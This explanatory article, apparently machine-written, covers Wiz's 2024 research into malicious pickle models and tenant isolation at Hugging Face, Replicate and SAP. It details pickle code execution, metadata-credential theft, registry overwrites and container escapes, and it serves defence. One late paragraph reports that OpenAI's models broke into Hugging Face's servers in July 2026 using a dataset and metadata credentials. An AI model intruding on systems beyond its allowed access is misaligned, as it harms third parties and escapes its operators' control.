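# Wiz Research and Hugging Face: malicious pickle models and the risk to other customers

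## How a model file can run code, and what was known by early 2024

On 4 April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz and the model-hosting platform Hugging Face published the results of joint security work. Wiz had uploaded an AI model that ran Wiz's own code on Hugging Face's machines, then obtained credentials that could have given it access to other customers' private models. Wiz had also found a way for one customer to overwrite other customers' apps in Spaces, Hugging Face's app-hosting service. The problem probably affected other companies too, because many AI providers run strangers' model files on shared machines, and a very common kind of model file is in effect a program.

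Wiz sells software that looks for weaknesses in companies' cloud systems. Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026). Hugging Face runs a website where people publish, download and try out AI models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion and said its platform had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. That sale has not closed. As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI,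 according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file, and most AI software is written in Python. Deserialization is the reverse step, which turns the file back into objects in a program's memory. For a model, this means loading it.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved object. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the small interpreter inside pickle that carries them out in order. The interpreter keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from at the top. Most instructions only handle data, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering values into a list. The danger comes from combining two others, GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL names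 a module (a file of Python code) and an item inside it, such as a function, which the interpreter fetches. REDUCE makes the interpreter take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function, and put the result back.

Pickle works this way because it has to handle objects of almost any type, including types that programmers define themselves, and often the only workable way to rebuild such an object is to call the function that makes it. A programmer can specify, in a method named `__reduce__`, which function pickle should call at loading time and with what arguments.

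Here is a complete pickle file, 29 bytes long, that does nothing worse than print a word:

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

| In the file | Instruction | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `builtins` and `print` | GLOBAL | Fetches Python's ordinary `print` function and puts it on the stack |
| `(` | MARK | Marks the current place on the stack |
| `S'hello'` | STRING | Puts the text "hello" on the stack |
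| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the mark into one set of arguments |
| `R` | REDUCE | Calls `print` with those arguments, and "hello" appears on the screen |
| `.` | STOP | Ends, and returns whatever is on top of the stack |

The program that loaded this file gets back `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because that is what `print` returns. By then the word is already on the screen, so checking after loading whether the result is a sensible model is too late to stop the code from running. A file that produces a working model may still be harmful, because an attacker can put a harmful call before the instructions that build the model.

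Those 29 bytes do not contain the code of `print`. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a pickle file stores only the name of a function and of its module. When the file is loaded, the interpreter imports the module if necessary and returns the object of that name. An attacker can therefore call only functions that already exist on the victim's computer. This hardly limits the attacker, because every copy of Python comes with a function that runs any text as Python code, and with others that pass commands to the operating system.

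Pickle got into model files mainly through PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building AI models. A trained model consists mostly of tensors, which are named grids of numbers. A Python program stores them in an ordinary dictionary, which pickle could already save. PyTorch's developers used pickle for their official format, and Liu and colleagues credit that decision with making pickle an industry standard. They also traced paths from model loading to pickle in four other libraries: NumPy, Joblib, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo.

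A modern PyTorch file is a zip archive. Nearly all of its bytes are raw numbers, but it also contains a small pickle file with instructions for assembling those numbers into named tensors. In early 2024, PyTorch's loading function carried out these instructions without restriction by default, so a few dozen malicious bytes could make an otherwise harmless file of many gigabytes dangerous.

### Safetensors

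Safetensors, a format Nicolas Patry developed at Hugging Face, stores only named tensors and a description of them, which does not require the ability to rebuild arbitrary Python objects. The file begins with an eight-byte field that gives the length of the text header that follows. The header lists each tensor's type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers.

Take a tensor named `w` with two rows and two columns of 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit number occupies 4 bytes, so the data come to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. The header is

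```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

which is 57 characters. The Safetensors library adds seven spaces to bring it to 64, a multiple of eight. The whole file is then 88 bytes:

| Position | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–7 | 8 bytes | The number 64, which is the length of the header |
| Bytes 8–71 | 64 bytes | The header text, including the seven spaces |
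| Bytes 72–87 | 16 bytes | The four numbers |

The offsets 0 and 16 count from the start of the data, so `w` occupies all of the last 16 bytes.

To load this, a program reads eight bytes as a whole number, reads 64 bytes of text, and parses the text as JSON, a simple notation for text, numbers and lists. According to Python's documentation, loading untrusted JSON, unlike loading an untrusted pickle, does not in itself make code execution possible. The program looks up `F32` in a short fixed list of number types, checks that a 2 by 2 grid of that type needs 16 bytes, and copies the bytes into memory. It never looks up a function by name. If an attacker replaced `F32` with the name of a dangerous function, the loader would reject the file for an unknown number type. If the attacker gave the tensor that name instead, the program would load the tensor under that name without running the function.

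The loader itself could still contain a bug. Hugging Face, together with the AI research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI, had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the library, and announced the outcome in May 2023. The auditors found no flaw that led to code execution. They did find missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are single files that different programs read as different formats, and the developers added the checks. An audit of the loader doesn't cover the other files that people often publish with a model, some of which can be Python code.

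### Shared machines

Loading a malicious pickle file on a laptop puts that laptop at risk. Hugging Face also loads models on its own computers so that users can try them, and a malicious file there can put other people's property at risk. Wiz distinguishes this attack, which targets the machine running the model, from two more familiar attacks that work through the model's inputs and outputs. In one, an attacker feeds a model odd inputs that make it predict wrongly. In the other, the attacker finds an input whose correct prediction causes damage later, for instance because the prediction contains a database command and the surrounding application uses the model's output without checking it.

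That machine usually serves many customers. Cloud providers call each customer a tenant, and cross-tenant access means one customer reaching another's data or programs. Providers keep tenants apart by running each program in a container, a package isolated from the other programs on the same computer. The stored package, before it is run, is called an image. Containers use few computing resources because they share the core of the operating system, but this sharing also makes the isolation between them weaker than the isolation between two separate computers.

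Hugging Face manages its containers with a system called Kubernetes. In Kubernetes, a pod is a running group of one or more containers, a node is the machine it runs on, and a cluster is the set of nodes managed together. Hugging Face runs several clusters across different regions and cloud providers. A pod that runs a stranger's model should have almost no permissions in the cluster. A node needs more, because it has to start the pods assigned to it and supply them with the passwords and keys they use, which Kubernetes calls secrets.

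A rented cloud machine also has to prove its identity to the cloud provider. It does this through a metadata service, an address inside the machine where programs can get the machine's identity and temporary credentials. Amazon calls its version IMDS. The service is meant for the machine's owner, but unless the owner has blocked access, a program in a container can also use it and then impersonate the whole node.

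The images are stored in a container registry, from which the platform fetches what it runs. Anyone with read access to a registry can copy other people's programs, and write access lets them replace those programs.

Wiz examined three of Hugging Face's services:

- The Inference API let people try a model from its web page without installing anything.
- Inference Endpoints ran models on dedicated machines for customers who wanted to build products on them.
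- Spaces hosts whole apps. The user supplies a Dockerfile, a short text file of commands from which the platform builds the app's image.

A company that rents out computers expects customers to run any code they like and isolates that code accordingly, but a company that accepts models may think of them as data. Wiz's researchers considered models to be code in practice, so they asked whether each service ran the model in isolation and whether the isolation was good enough.

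### Warnings before April 2024

None of the facts about pickle were new. Early versions of Python refused to call a function while loading a pickle file unless a programmer had marked the function as safe. The developers replaced this safeguard with a warning in version 2.3, in 2003. In a design document on Python's website, they explained that the checks gave "a false sense of security", because nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that they worked, and bugs in the previous version made them easy to get around. They thought it better for people to know that a format was insecure than to trust one that nobody had properly examined.

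Python's warning about pickle has become blunter since version 3.1. The manual for that version described pickle as "not intended to be secure against erroneous or maliciously constructed data". The current manual has "is not secure" in bold and advises people to load only data they trust.

Security researchers had also worked out the attack in detail. Marco Slaviero's 2011 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Sour Pickles*, showed how to write attack code directly in pickle's instructions. Batchelder's blog post of June 2020, *Pickle's nine flaws*, listed insecurity first among flaws ordered roughly by importance, though he did not tell people never to use the format. In 2021 Trail of Bits focused on machine learning and released fickling, a tool that can take apart a pickle file or insert code into one.

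All of this reached programmers who knew that they were using pickle, but someone who downloads a model and loads it with one line of PyTorch may never see the word "pickle".

By early 2024, Hugging Face itself hosted files of this kind. The software company JFrog had been scanning new uploads several times a day, and in late February its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models containing harmful code. The news article *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95% were PyTorch models and the rest were TensorFlow Keras, a format that has its own way of running code. Around half could hijack objects on a user's device, which is a vague category. Around a fifth opened a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker send it commands. Hugging Face already scanned uploads and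 labelled such files unsafe, but people could still download them.

JFrog examined one PyTorch model, from a new user called baller423. It used the `__reduce__` method to open a reverse shell, with separate code for Windows and other systems. The shell connected to an address belonging to KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggested that researchers were behind it. A near-identical model then appeared under another account. It connected to an address at a data centre, and its Hugging Face page carried a message not to download it. JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server. No commands arrived, and the connection dropped after a day.

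The safest reading of JFrog's report is that about 100 models would run somebody's code on loading, and that an unknown and perhaps small share of them were meant to hurt anyone. JFrog says that it counted only real, harmful payloads and excluded false positives. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bounty hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. One payload just opened the calculator on a Mac, and JFrog's own team had uploaded a model that slipped past Hugging Face's scanner. JFrog objected to the researchers' work because a working reverse shell to a real address is dangerous whoever wrote it. Users had reported another model from the second account as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

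JFrog was concerned about people who download models to their own computers. The security startup HiddenLayer targeted a service on the platform, the bot that converts pickle models to the safer Safetensors format. A converter has to load the old file before it can write the new one. HiddenLayer's researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. An attacker who did this could have proposed changes to other people's models under a name their owners trusted, and could have replaced the models outright.

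## What Wiz did on Hugging Face's systems

Sagi Tzadik, Shir Tamari, Nir Ohfeld, Ronen Shustin and Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz did the research. They specialise in isolation flaws in cloud services, and they wanted to know whether a customer's model was isolated well enough to stop someone already running code inside from getting out.

They tried it twice, once with a model and once with an app. Both attempts started from what Hugging Face let any user do.

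### Through the Inference API

The model was a copy of gpt2, a small, old language model that anyone can download. Its files include the settings Hugging Face's software needs to run it, so a copy works on the platform. Wiz used pickle's ability to call functions to make the copy run Wiz's code when loaded, then uploaded it as a private model, which other users cannot see. When Wiz sent the model a question through the Inference API, Hugging Face's machine loaded the file to answer it, and the code opened a reverse shell to Wiz.

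Opening a new connection for every check was inconvenient, so Wiz made another version of the malicious model. When loaded, it altered a couple of functions in Hugging Face's Python code that handle a model's output. Ordinary questions still got normal gpt2 answers, but if a question contained a keyword Wiz had chosen, the machine ran a command and returned the result as the model's reply.

Wiz did this for convenience, but it also gets around a common precaution, which is to block outgoing connections from the machines that run models. Blocking them would stop a reverse shell but not the keyword version, which needed only the service's normal traffic of questions and answers. Someone who tried the model for a few minutes would have found it working properly.

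Hugging Face scanned uploads with picklescan, an open-source tool for pickle files, and a general malware scanner. Files that looked dangerous only got a warning label. Wiz found that Hugging Face would still run flagged files on its own machines, because many people used PyTorch's pickle files and the platform had to support them. Wiz did not report whether the scans flagged the altered gpt2, but Hugging Face would have run it either way.

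JFrog had written about the danger to people who download a malicious file, and a warning can help them decide whether to download it. A warning is much less useful when the file is about to run on Hugging Face's own servers, because the attacker uploaded it and, if the model is private, hardly anyone else will see the warning.

Refusing to run flagged files would have been an obvious but limited improvement. JFrog's team had already got a model past the scanner, and a stricter scanner would have blocked more harmless models as well as malicious ones. So Hugging Face had to assume that hostile code would sometimes run, and rely on the surrounding environment to contain it.

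The code ran in a pod in a Kubernetes cluster on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. It ran as root, the user account with full administrative privileges, according to WatchGuard's *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap* (2024), a podcast episode in which Marc Laliberte described a later talk by two of the researchers. Root inside a container does not by itself give control of the node, and Laliberte recalled that the container's permissions were too weak to give access to the whole cluster. The researchers got around this limit by using an identity with more permissions.

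Wiz's researchers had encountered EKS so often that they had written a playbook of its common misconfigurations. Following it, they found that their pod could reach the node's metadata service and get the node's temporary credentials. A network restriction should have blocked that access, but Amazon did not impose one by default. Researchers at the security company Calif were surprised to find the same thing while working from a compromised EKS pod. Wiz describes the weakness as fairly common and had used it in a public hacking contest before looking at Hugging Face.

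At this point Wiz had an identity that worked in Amazon's cloud, but it wanted one that worked in the Kubernetes cluster. A node legitimately needs both, so Amazon provides a tool that exchanges AWS credentials for a cluster credential. The exchange worked for Wiz because its AWS credentials were genuine and didn't show that code in a copy of gpt2 had requested them.

The tool needs the cluster's name, and the researchers guessed wrong a couple of times. Then they noticed that the node's identity also let them look up descriptions of Hugging Face's virtual machines at Amazon, which had a label containing the name. That permission was a default too. Removing it would have slowed Wiz down, but nobody should rely on a cluster's name staying secret as if it were a password.

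With the new credential, Wiz could act as a node in the cluster. It listed all the pods in the cluster, looked up the details of its own pod, and read that pod's secrets. Kubernetes normally lets a node read only the secrets used by pods assigned to it, and a mechanism called NodeRestriction limits what the node can change. Calif struggled with NodeRestriction in its own attempt. Nothing in Wiz's description suggests that it bypassed either limit, since the secrets it read belonged to a pod running on that node.

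The last barrier is the limit on what the secrets can open. A pod that runs a stranger's model should not hold secrets that give access to anything belonging to someone else. Wiz reported that an attacker could use the secrets to move from one part of the cluster to others, which is called lateral movement, and that in the wrong hands they could have had "a significant impact on the platform." Wiz did not say what the secrets were or which systems they opened. This is the biggest gap in its account, because the risk to other customers' models depends on those details.

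### Through the Spaces build system

Spaces is designed to run users' programs, so running code there is easy. Wiz first put its code in the Dockerfile line that sets which program runs when the app starts, and the code ran. The researchers explored the environment and found it "quite restrictive and isolated". Hugging Face had evidently prepared for hostile apps, and the answer to Wiz's opening question seems to have been yes for a running app.

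The platform runs some lines of a Dockerfile earlier, while it is still building the image. Wiz moved its code to those lines, hoping it would run in a different environment, and it did. A build system has to send the finished image somewhere, so it needs at least one network connection that a running app doesn't. The researchers checked the open connections and found one to an internal container registry.

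The registry held other customers' images as well as Wiz's. From the build step, Wiz could download every image and upload replacements. Wiz attributed this to "insufficient scoping", meaning permissions broader than the job requires. A build only has to store its own image, so its write permission should have been limited to that image. Wiz's advice to require authentication "even for internal container registries" suggests that this one may not have required any. If so, its main protection was the assumption that no outsider would be on that network.

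Overwriting other people's images is more harmful than reading them, though reading them already exposes the app's code and sometimes a password left in by mistake. Suppose a company runs a Space that summarises its clients' documents. An attacker could download the image, add a few lines that send a copy of every document elsewhere, and upload the result in place of the original. The next time the platform fetched that image, it would run the attacker's version. The company's source code would be unchanged, and its clients would see the same app at the same address. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something that the victim already trusts and will run.

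Such an attack also makes good isolation elsewhere much less useful. In *Push-Pull-Pwn*, a conference talk on registries at several cloud providers including Hugging Face, Ben-Sasson (2026) pointed out that customer environments, production systems and developers' own computers may all fetch images from the same registry. Someone who can write to that registry can therefore get into environments that have no direct connection to one another. On Spaces, the restrictions on running apps would have done little to protect the company in the example, because the attacker's code would have arrived as part of the company's own app, with that app's access.

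It is unclear how many customers were exposed this way. In April 2024 Wiz wrote that the registry "also served more of Hugging Face's customers". Wiz later wrote, in an undated incident entry, that it served all of them. The April wording is safer, because Hugging Face ran several clusters and may well have had more than one registry.

None of this required a pickle file or even a model, so the registry would have been just as open if Hugging Face had banned pickle files the year before. Readers of Hugging Face's own post about the research could miss this, because it says that Wiz ran code "thanks to pickle" and discusses the format at length, but never mentions the registry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* could also mislead readers, because it placed the flaws in the uploaded models rather than in the machines that ran the models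 and built the apps.

### How far the access went

Wiz's code could stay in its pod throughout the attack, request the node's credentials over the network, and use them. The introduction to Wiz's post says the team used "container escape techniques" to break out and compromise the entire service, but the steps in the post don't include a container escape in the usual sense, which is getting from a container into the host machine's operating system through a bug or excessive privileges.

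The difference between a bug in container software and a misconfiguration may not matter much to a customer whose model is at stake, but it matters a good deal for what other companies should conclude. A bug can threaten every platform that uses the software until someone repairs it, whereas a platform can block its pods from the metadata service immediately. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said that containers were not "a secure enough barrier between tenants", and gave both vulnerabilities and misconfiguration as reasons. He may well be right, but Wiz's published findings on Hugging Face are evidence only for the part about misconfiguration.

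In its April post, Wiz mostly avoids saying whether it reached other customers' models. It writes that it "could gain cross-tenant access" and that secrets in shared environments "may often lead to" such access. CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, published the same day, is equally conditional. But around the same time, Luttwak and Tamari, Wiz's head of research, told The Information that the commands they could run on Hugging Face's servers let them access and edit customers' private models.

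The later incident entry is even firmer in places, saying that the researchers were able to "achieve cross-tenant access to other customers' models, spaces and datasets". But its opening summary says only that a malicious model "could have" gained such access, and calls the supply-chain attack through Spaces theoretical.

These statements may all describe the same event. The best reading of the evidence is probably that the researchers found a working key to the store of private models, confirmed that it worked, and stopped there. That would count as cross-tenant access because Wiz could have opened customers' files, even if it never did. Wiz does not spell this out in any of its accounts.

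Ben-Sasson and Tzadik presented the research at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2024. The abstract for *Isolation or Hallucination?* (Ben-Sasson and Tzadik, 2024) makes stronger claims than the April post. They wrote that they had gained access to customers' private models, datasets and prompts, and "global write privileges" that would have let them plant backdoors in popular models. They also described the technique as novel. Using a model to get in may have been new, but the step from pod to node was not, as Wiz's own hacking contest shows.

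The abstract combines what happened on more than one platform, including Replicate, another company that runs customers' models. In WatchGuard's summary of the talk, the prompts came from Replicate. So at least one item on the list probably has nothing to do with Hugging Face, and the abstract doesn't specify which platform the others came from.

Ben-Sasson's remarks to reporters have the same problem. "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", he told TechTarget, referring to Hugging Face, Replicate and the software company SAP combined. In SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024), the millions are "public and private AI models", which is a different claim, since anyone can download a public model. In April, Wiz had used "millions" for the private models and apps that attackers might reach across AI providers in general. Nobody has published how many private models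 Wiz could reach at Hugging Face alone.

Laliberte gave the most detailed account of what the speakers said about Hugging Face. He said that day that the researchers had gained read and write access to all public and private models on the platform, including those that Hugging Face ran itself. This would be the talk's main addition to the April post, in which Wiz says only that it could overwrite images in the registry. The ability to change models would put everyone who downloads them at risk. Laliberte's account also fits what The Information had reported. But he was giving a quick spoken summary, which he described as high-level, and he got some technical points wrong (he called the metadata service a configuration file). WatchGuard's episode is therefore decent evidence that the speakers claimed write access to models, but poor evidence of how they got it or whether they tested it.

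Later talks have not cleared this up. In *The Problem with AI Cloud*, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2025) again described what attackers "can compromise". *Push-Pull-Pwn* says the researchers poisoned images with their own code in several engagements, but it covers five companies and doesn't say at which ones. Researchers can confirm write access harmlessly by uploading a new image that nobody uses. None of these accounts says that Wiz replaced a Hugging Face customer's image or altered a customer's model.

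Hugging Face could have settled whether Wiz was able to reach customers' data, but its post neither confirms nor denies it. In the post, the company concedes that Wiz found "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and says it has resolved all the issues. Both companies had reasons to choose their words carefully. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from a dramatic finding, while Hugging Face benefits from a modest one. By the time they published, Hugging Face had also become a user of Wiz's products.

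Businesses that paid for Inference Endpoints learned even less, because Wiz named that service in the heading above the first attack but described only steps that took place in the Inference API. Their dedicated machines might have protected them, depending on what the secrets gave access to.

Neither company says in its post when Wiz first got in, when Wiz told Hugging Face, or when anything was repaired. Wiz says only that the work took place "in recent months", so it is unclear how long the two routes were open. The posts also leave out whether anyone else had used the routes and whether Hugging Face had searched its records to find out. Such a search might have been difficult, because an intruder on the first route would have been using a node's genuine credentials, and some of their activity would have looked like the node's normal activity. The lack of any reported abuse is therefore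 only weak evidence that there was none.

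## The fixes, and whether customers stayed separated from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, Wiz published its recommended fixes, and Hugging Face announced that it had fixed everything. Neither company said whether this included the specific fixes Wiz recommended, though Hugging Face probably made at least some of them.

Wiz recommended a hop limit on the metadata service to stop a pod from taking on its node's identity. For the image store, the other route Wiz used, it recommended limiting access and requiring authentication, even on an internal registry. Hugging Face wrote that "we have resolved all issues related to the exploit" but did not describe the repairs.

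### How the two repairs work

Data crosses a network in packets, and each packet carries a counter that starts at a value called the hop limit. Every device that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero.

A program running directly on a node receives the metadata service's replies without any forwarding. A program in a pod normally has its own virtual network connection, so the node has to forward the reply to it. If the limit is 1, forwarding brings the counter to 0 and the node discards the reply, whereas a limit of 2 leaves the counter at 1 and the reply reaches the pod. This setting can therefore determine whether a malicious model gets the node's credentials.

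The hop limit works only with version 2 of Amazon's service, IMDSv2, which requires a program to obtain a token before requesting anything else. The limit applies to the reply containing the token, so a pod can send its request but never receives the token and can't get the credentials. The owner also has to turn off version 1, which needs no token, and avoid running untrusted pods directly on the node's own network, where there is no extra hop.

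This change can break pods that use the node's identity for ordinary work, such as reading files from cloud storage. Their owner has to give them their own identities first. Microsoft says AI pods on Azure, its own cloud, have legitimate reasons to call the metadata service, so a call from a compromised pod looks routine in the logs. Monitoring for misuse is therefore a poor substitute for blocking access.

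A registry with authentication checks credentials before it sends or accepts an image, which keeps out programs that have none. But a build needs a credential to store its image, and if the commands in the user's Dockerfile can find one that opens the whole registry, an attacker has the same access Wiz had. The platform could give each build a short-lived credential for one image, or upload the image from a separate program that the user's commands can't reach. Wiz's advice to limit access presumably covers this, and limiting access probably matters more than authentication.

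With both repairs in place, a malicious model would still run and could use whatever its own pod can reach. Hugging Face wrote that it had also segmented the areas where models run, which means dividing the system so that code in one part cannot connect to the others. It listed this among its general measures against pickle and gave no date, so some of the work may have been done before Wiz got in.

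### Who checked the repairs

Hugging Face had also adopted two Wiz products, one that looks for known vulnerabilities and one that checks a company's cloud settings for mistakes, such as a metadata service open to every pod. Hugging Face built its own software on top of them to repair some problems automatically, mostly in Spaces. These tools may well have made the platform safer.

The fixes also gave the two companies a commercial tie, with Wiz as Hugging Face's supplier. Readers in April 2024 had two accounts of the repairs, one from each company. Hugging Face's post named a favourite feature of Wiz's software, and Wiz's post presented its products as a way to find the kind of weakness it described. Neither company stood to gain from announcing that a repair was incomplete. This isn't evidence that any repair failed, but an outsider's confirmation would count for more than the two companies'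 agreement.

A penetration test, in which a company has people attack its systems to find weaknesses, could have helped confirm that the repairs worked. Wiz wrote that Hugging Face was going through its annual test to make sure it had sufficiently dealt with the findings. This means Hugging Face declared all the issues resolved before the test had finished, and neither company appears to have published the result.

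SAP's case shows why retesting matters. Wiz reported flaws in SAP's AI service on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one on 16 February and might have believed then that the problem was resolved. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed the fix using two new vulnerabilities. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, according to the timeline in Wiz's *SAPwned*.

### Replicate and SAP

Wiz wrote in April 2024 that it did not think the weaknesses were unique to Hugging Face. By then it had reported similar problems to two other companies.

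One was Replicate, where customers upload a model as a complete container image. Their code runs by design, so an attacker doesn't need pickle. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a pod that was in some ways better protected than the one at Hugging Face. It had no Kubernetes account, so the researchers couldn't send commands to the cluster, and it lacked the privileges that would have made it easy to escape to the node.

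But their container shared its network connection with another container in the same pod. The other container had an open, unencrypted connection to a central queue, where Replicate kept many customers' requests until a model could answer them. The queue required a password, which the researchers did not have, so they inserted their own commands into the other container's connection, which had already passed the password check. Wiz recommended authentication as the fix for Hugging Face's registry, but it did not protect Replicate's queue, because an attacker could use a session that someone else had already opened.

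To test what they could do with this, the researchers chose a request from a second account of their own and redirected its results to a server they controlled. They received both the question and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer. This is much clearer evidence than Wiz published about Hugging Face, because it shows one customer account reaching another's data. A real attacker could almost certainly have done the same to everyone else in the queue.

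Wiz told Replicate in January 2024 and published the finding that May, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. According to nickstenning's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* on the company's blog, Replicate fully mitigated the flaw within 24 hours. It encrypted all internal traffic, so that a neighbour could no longer read the connection or insert commands into it, and removed the network privileges that model containers had needed for the attack. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Outsiders can match each of these measures to a step in Wiz's attack, which they cannot do with Hugging Face's statement.

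SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models on data from their other business systems. SAP had clearly expected hostile code, since it stopped customers' containers from running as root and blocked almost all of their network traffic. But the researchers found a setting that SAP had failed to forbid, and used it to run their program under an identity exempt from the traffic rules.

Behind that barrier, six file stores on SAP's internal network held customers' code and training data and required no password. An old management service also required no password, and the researchers used it to make themselves administrators of the whole cluster. They could then read the keys that customers had given SAP for their accounts with other providers, such as Amazon. An attacker could have used those keys to reach systems that SAP did not run. The researchers also found credentials for reading and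 replacing images in SAP's registries, the same access that Wiz had in Hugging Face's build system.

Wiz concluded that stronger protection on those internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. It also wrote that its research had compromised no customer data, although it had gained access to customers' private files. Wiz presumably meant that nobody took or misused the files.

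SC Media counted SAP as the third AI service where Wiz had found customers poorly separated. The three cases show that the problem was not unique to Hugging Face. They are little evidence of how common it was, because Wiz had less reason to write about platforms that kept its researchers out.

### One flaw at several providers

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) offers a better comparison. It describes what happened after Wiz used the same flaw against many providers, and reports that Wiz compromised more than ten of them.

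The flaw was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that lets programs in containers use a machine's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. To do this, the toolkit makes some of the node's files available inside the container. It checked that all the file locations were safe before attaching them one by one, but attaching one could change where the next one led. A specially made image could use this to access the node's entire file system. This was a true container escape, unlike Wiz's route at Hugging Face, and it worked for anyone who could choose the image. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.16.2.

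In the abstract for a 2025 Black Hat talk, the researchers wrote that every major AI platform they tested was susceptible. The container therefore failed on all of them, and the consequences depended on the rest of each provider's design.

The exposure was worst at DigitalOcean's Paperspace service. Slides by Ben-Sasson and Riancho show that the node held powerful Kubernetes credentials. The cluster had more than 700 nodes, and with those credentials the researchers could access all the customers' models and secrets, as well as source code.

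At Replicate, they found the central queue again. This time they could read its password from the node, so they did not need to inject commands into another program's connection. Replicate's encryption had closed that earlier route, but the company still kept many customers' requests in one place and left the password on a machine that ran untrusted models. The exposure was limited, and Replicate's defenders noticed the intrusion.

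On Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, escaping the container gave the researchers no access to other customers, probably because Azure had a second barrier of the kind they recommend. At the end of their slides, they advise providers never to rely on a container alone, and to add a virtual machine or a tool such as gVisor, which stands between a container and the core of the operating system. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, someone who breaks out of a container finds no other customer's data there.

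In the abstract for another version of the talk, Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld also attributed the range of outcomes to the services' architecture and security practices. Their comparison supports this better than a series of unrelated break-ins could, because the flaw was the same each time. It doesn't show how often providers get the design right, since the researchers chose three cases out of more than ten, evidently for their contrast.

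Hugging Face was not one of the three, so the comparison doesn't test its repairs. Its 2024 design did share a weakness with Paperspace's. In both, the node's credentials could be used to get into the cluster, though Hugging Face's seem to have been less powerful.

Updating the toolkit was necessary but would not have solved the problem for long. In 2025 Wiz disclosed another flaw in the same software, which let a malicious container take full control of the machine it ran on. Nvidia rated its severity 9.0 out of 10, SecurityWeek reported, and the danger was again greatest for AI services that run different customers' containers on shared machines. Providers deciding what to leave on their nodes have reason to expect a third flaw of this kind.

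### Hugging Face after April 2024

Eight weeks after the joint announcement, Hugging Face disclosed a real intrusion. On 31 May 2024 it told customers that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and that the intruder might have obtained "a subset of Spaces' secrets", according to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. People store these secrets with an app so that it can use other services, and a thief can often use them on those services without accessing Hugging Face again.

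Hugging Face cancelled the access tokens it found among the exposed secrets and notified the people affected. It brought in outside investigators and reported the incident to the police and data protection agencies. BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets* lists the changes that followed. The company moved Spaces secrets into a key management service, which protects keys and controls their use. It removed organisation-wide tokens, which had made it hard to trace who had done what. It also planned to replace its older tokens, which gave broad read or write access, with ones that owners can restrict to particular tasks.

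There is no good evidence that the intruder used the route Wiz had found through Spaces' build system, although the timing might suggest it. Hugging Face did not disclose the method or how many people were affected. The changes it announced dealt with how secrets are stored and what they can access, not with builds or the registry, and would have been sensible after almost any theft of secrets. The incident does show that an intruder could still reach some customers' secrets on Spaces after Hugging Face had declared Wiz's findings resolved.

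In 2025 Hugging Face folded the Inference API, the service that ran Wiz's altered gpt2, into a new service called Inference Providers. The new service passes many requests to outside companies, and Replicate was one of the first. Hugging Face kept a smaller service on its own machines, mainly for models that don't need a graphics processor. A user's request may now go to a company that separates customers in its own way, so Hugging Face's fixes protect only part of the traffic. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's own machines still load pickle files that users upload. The company decided in 2024 to keep allowing the format, but it can store those files without running them.

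In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used an uploaded dataset, not a pickle model, to run code on a worker machine, then gained control of a node and obtained credentials for several internal clusters. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and later said that five datasets were the only customer content the intruder had accessed.

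Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the intrusion, which confirms that the intruder moved from a production pod "into cloud metadata". Wiz took the same path in 2024. The pod processed datasets, so this does not prove that Hugging Face had failed to repair the Inference API. But more than two years after Wiz recommended blocking pods from reaching the metadata service, at least one pod that handled strangers' files could still reach it. In July 2026, Hugging Face listed extra "guardrails" on its clusters among its repairs but did not mention the metadata service.

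## The dispute over pickle files from 2024 to 2026

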